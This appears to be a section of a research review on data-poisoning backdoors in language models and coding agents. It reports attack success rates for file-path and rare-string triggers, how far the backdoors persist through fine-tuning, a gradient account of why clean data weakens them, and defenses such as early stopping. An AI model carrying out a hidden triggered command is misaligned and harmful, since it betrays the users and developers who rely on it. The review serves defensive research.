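| Rare string | 4 billion | 11% (4–20%) | 1.8% |

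The paper's main figure of about 92 percent is for 32 attempts. Using 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but a single attempt with the file path succeeded only about half the time. Models trained without poison never produced the command. Without the trigger, agents built from poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts and did about as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned ones.

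The sample conversations were much less effective. With the file-path trigger, the ASR on the largest model was 3 percent in 32 attempts, and with the rare string it was close to zero at every model size. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can easily overwrite a response the model has learned to imitate, but don't correct something it has learned as a fact.

Using fewer poisoned documents left a much weaker backdoor. In single runs with the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, cutting the number of documents to 2,500 reduced the attack success rate in 32 attempts from 20 to 1.4 percent. With 2,500 documents, a single attempt succeeded less than 0.1 percent of the time.

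The attack success rate (ASR) for the file path clearly rises with model size, but this may not reflect a difference in persistence. Measuring persistence requires the ASR before the later training, and the newly pretrained models could not yet follow the conversation format used in the tests. In the largest model, the ASR for the file path was 30 percent after pretraining and 92 percent after supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made the backdoor usable instead of removing it, and the later stages hardly changed the ASR. Larger models may have kept the backdoor better, learned it better, or been better at writing the command.

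### Why the results differ

Model size could explain why backdoors survived in Claude but vanished in small open-weight models, but the open-weight results give this little support. Zhan and colleagues found the highest remaining attack success rate in their middle-sized model, while Cui and colleagues found it in their smallest for simple triggers. Neither experiment isolates the effect of size, because Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and Cui and colleagues used triggers of different lengths in different models. Nobody has tested how well the same code backdoor persists in a family of open-weight models that extends to very large sizes.

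**What the clean data changes.** Zhan and colleagues use a standard approximation to show what one step of clean training does to a backdoor:

$$\ell_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the loss on the payload when the prompt contains the trigger, so a higher value means a weaker backdoor, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises its loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the clean step weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Zhan and colleagues found a negative product in ordinary backdoored models at all three sizes, which fits the large drop in ASR.

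Examples that pair the trigger with normal behaviour should weaken the backdoor most, because they train the model to give a different answer to the same prompt. This would explain why the backdoor in the small replication disappeared so quickly. Clean examples of the same task should have a weaker effect, and examples of unrelated tasks should have the weakest.

The clean gradient also shrinks as the model learns the clean data. In the agent experiment, the developer's 3,000 steps had already covered the same 5,000 examples almost five times, which may be why repeating them achieved so little. Likewise, the sleeper-agents models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training may have had little left to correct. However, the approximation covers only one small step, and both gradients change as training continues.

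**When the poison was introduced.** Souly and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning through OpenAI's service may have changed only a small part of GPT-3.5-turbo, leaving a backdoor that was easy to remove. Pretraining changes every weight, but backdoors planted then do not always persist. Souly and colleagues note that when Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those that made models comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

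The payload may explain this better than the timing. A newly pretrained model has not learned to refuse harmful requests, so safety training greatly changes how it responds to them. That change can extend to prompts with the trigger. Ordinary safety data contains little about gibberish or the download command in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

### Preventing the backdoor during training

Developers who train on other people's data can also try to stop the model from learning the backdoor. Wan and colleagues noticed that their 3-billion-parameter model learned the ordinary task well before it learned the "James Bond" backdoor. They tested two defenses based on this difference.

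| Training | ASR | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs at the normal learning rate | 93% | – |
| Stopping after two epochs | 21% | 4.5% |
| Ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate | 30% | 8.0% |

Stopping early was better on both measures, but it helps only if the model learns the backdoor later than the task. Several of Mada's models needed only one epoch to learn the Linux kernel backdoor. An attacker can also overcome a lower learning rate by adding more poisoned examples, as the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments showed. More poisoned examples can also overcome the larger batches that Wang and colleagues recommend.

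A developer who doesn't know about the poison can't use the ASR to decide when to stop. They would have to accept some loss of accuracy every time they train on outside data, whether or not the data is poisoned. Someone who downloads a finished model can't take any of these precautions, because its publisher chose the number of epochs and the learning rate.
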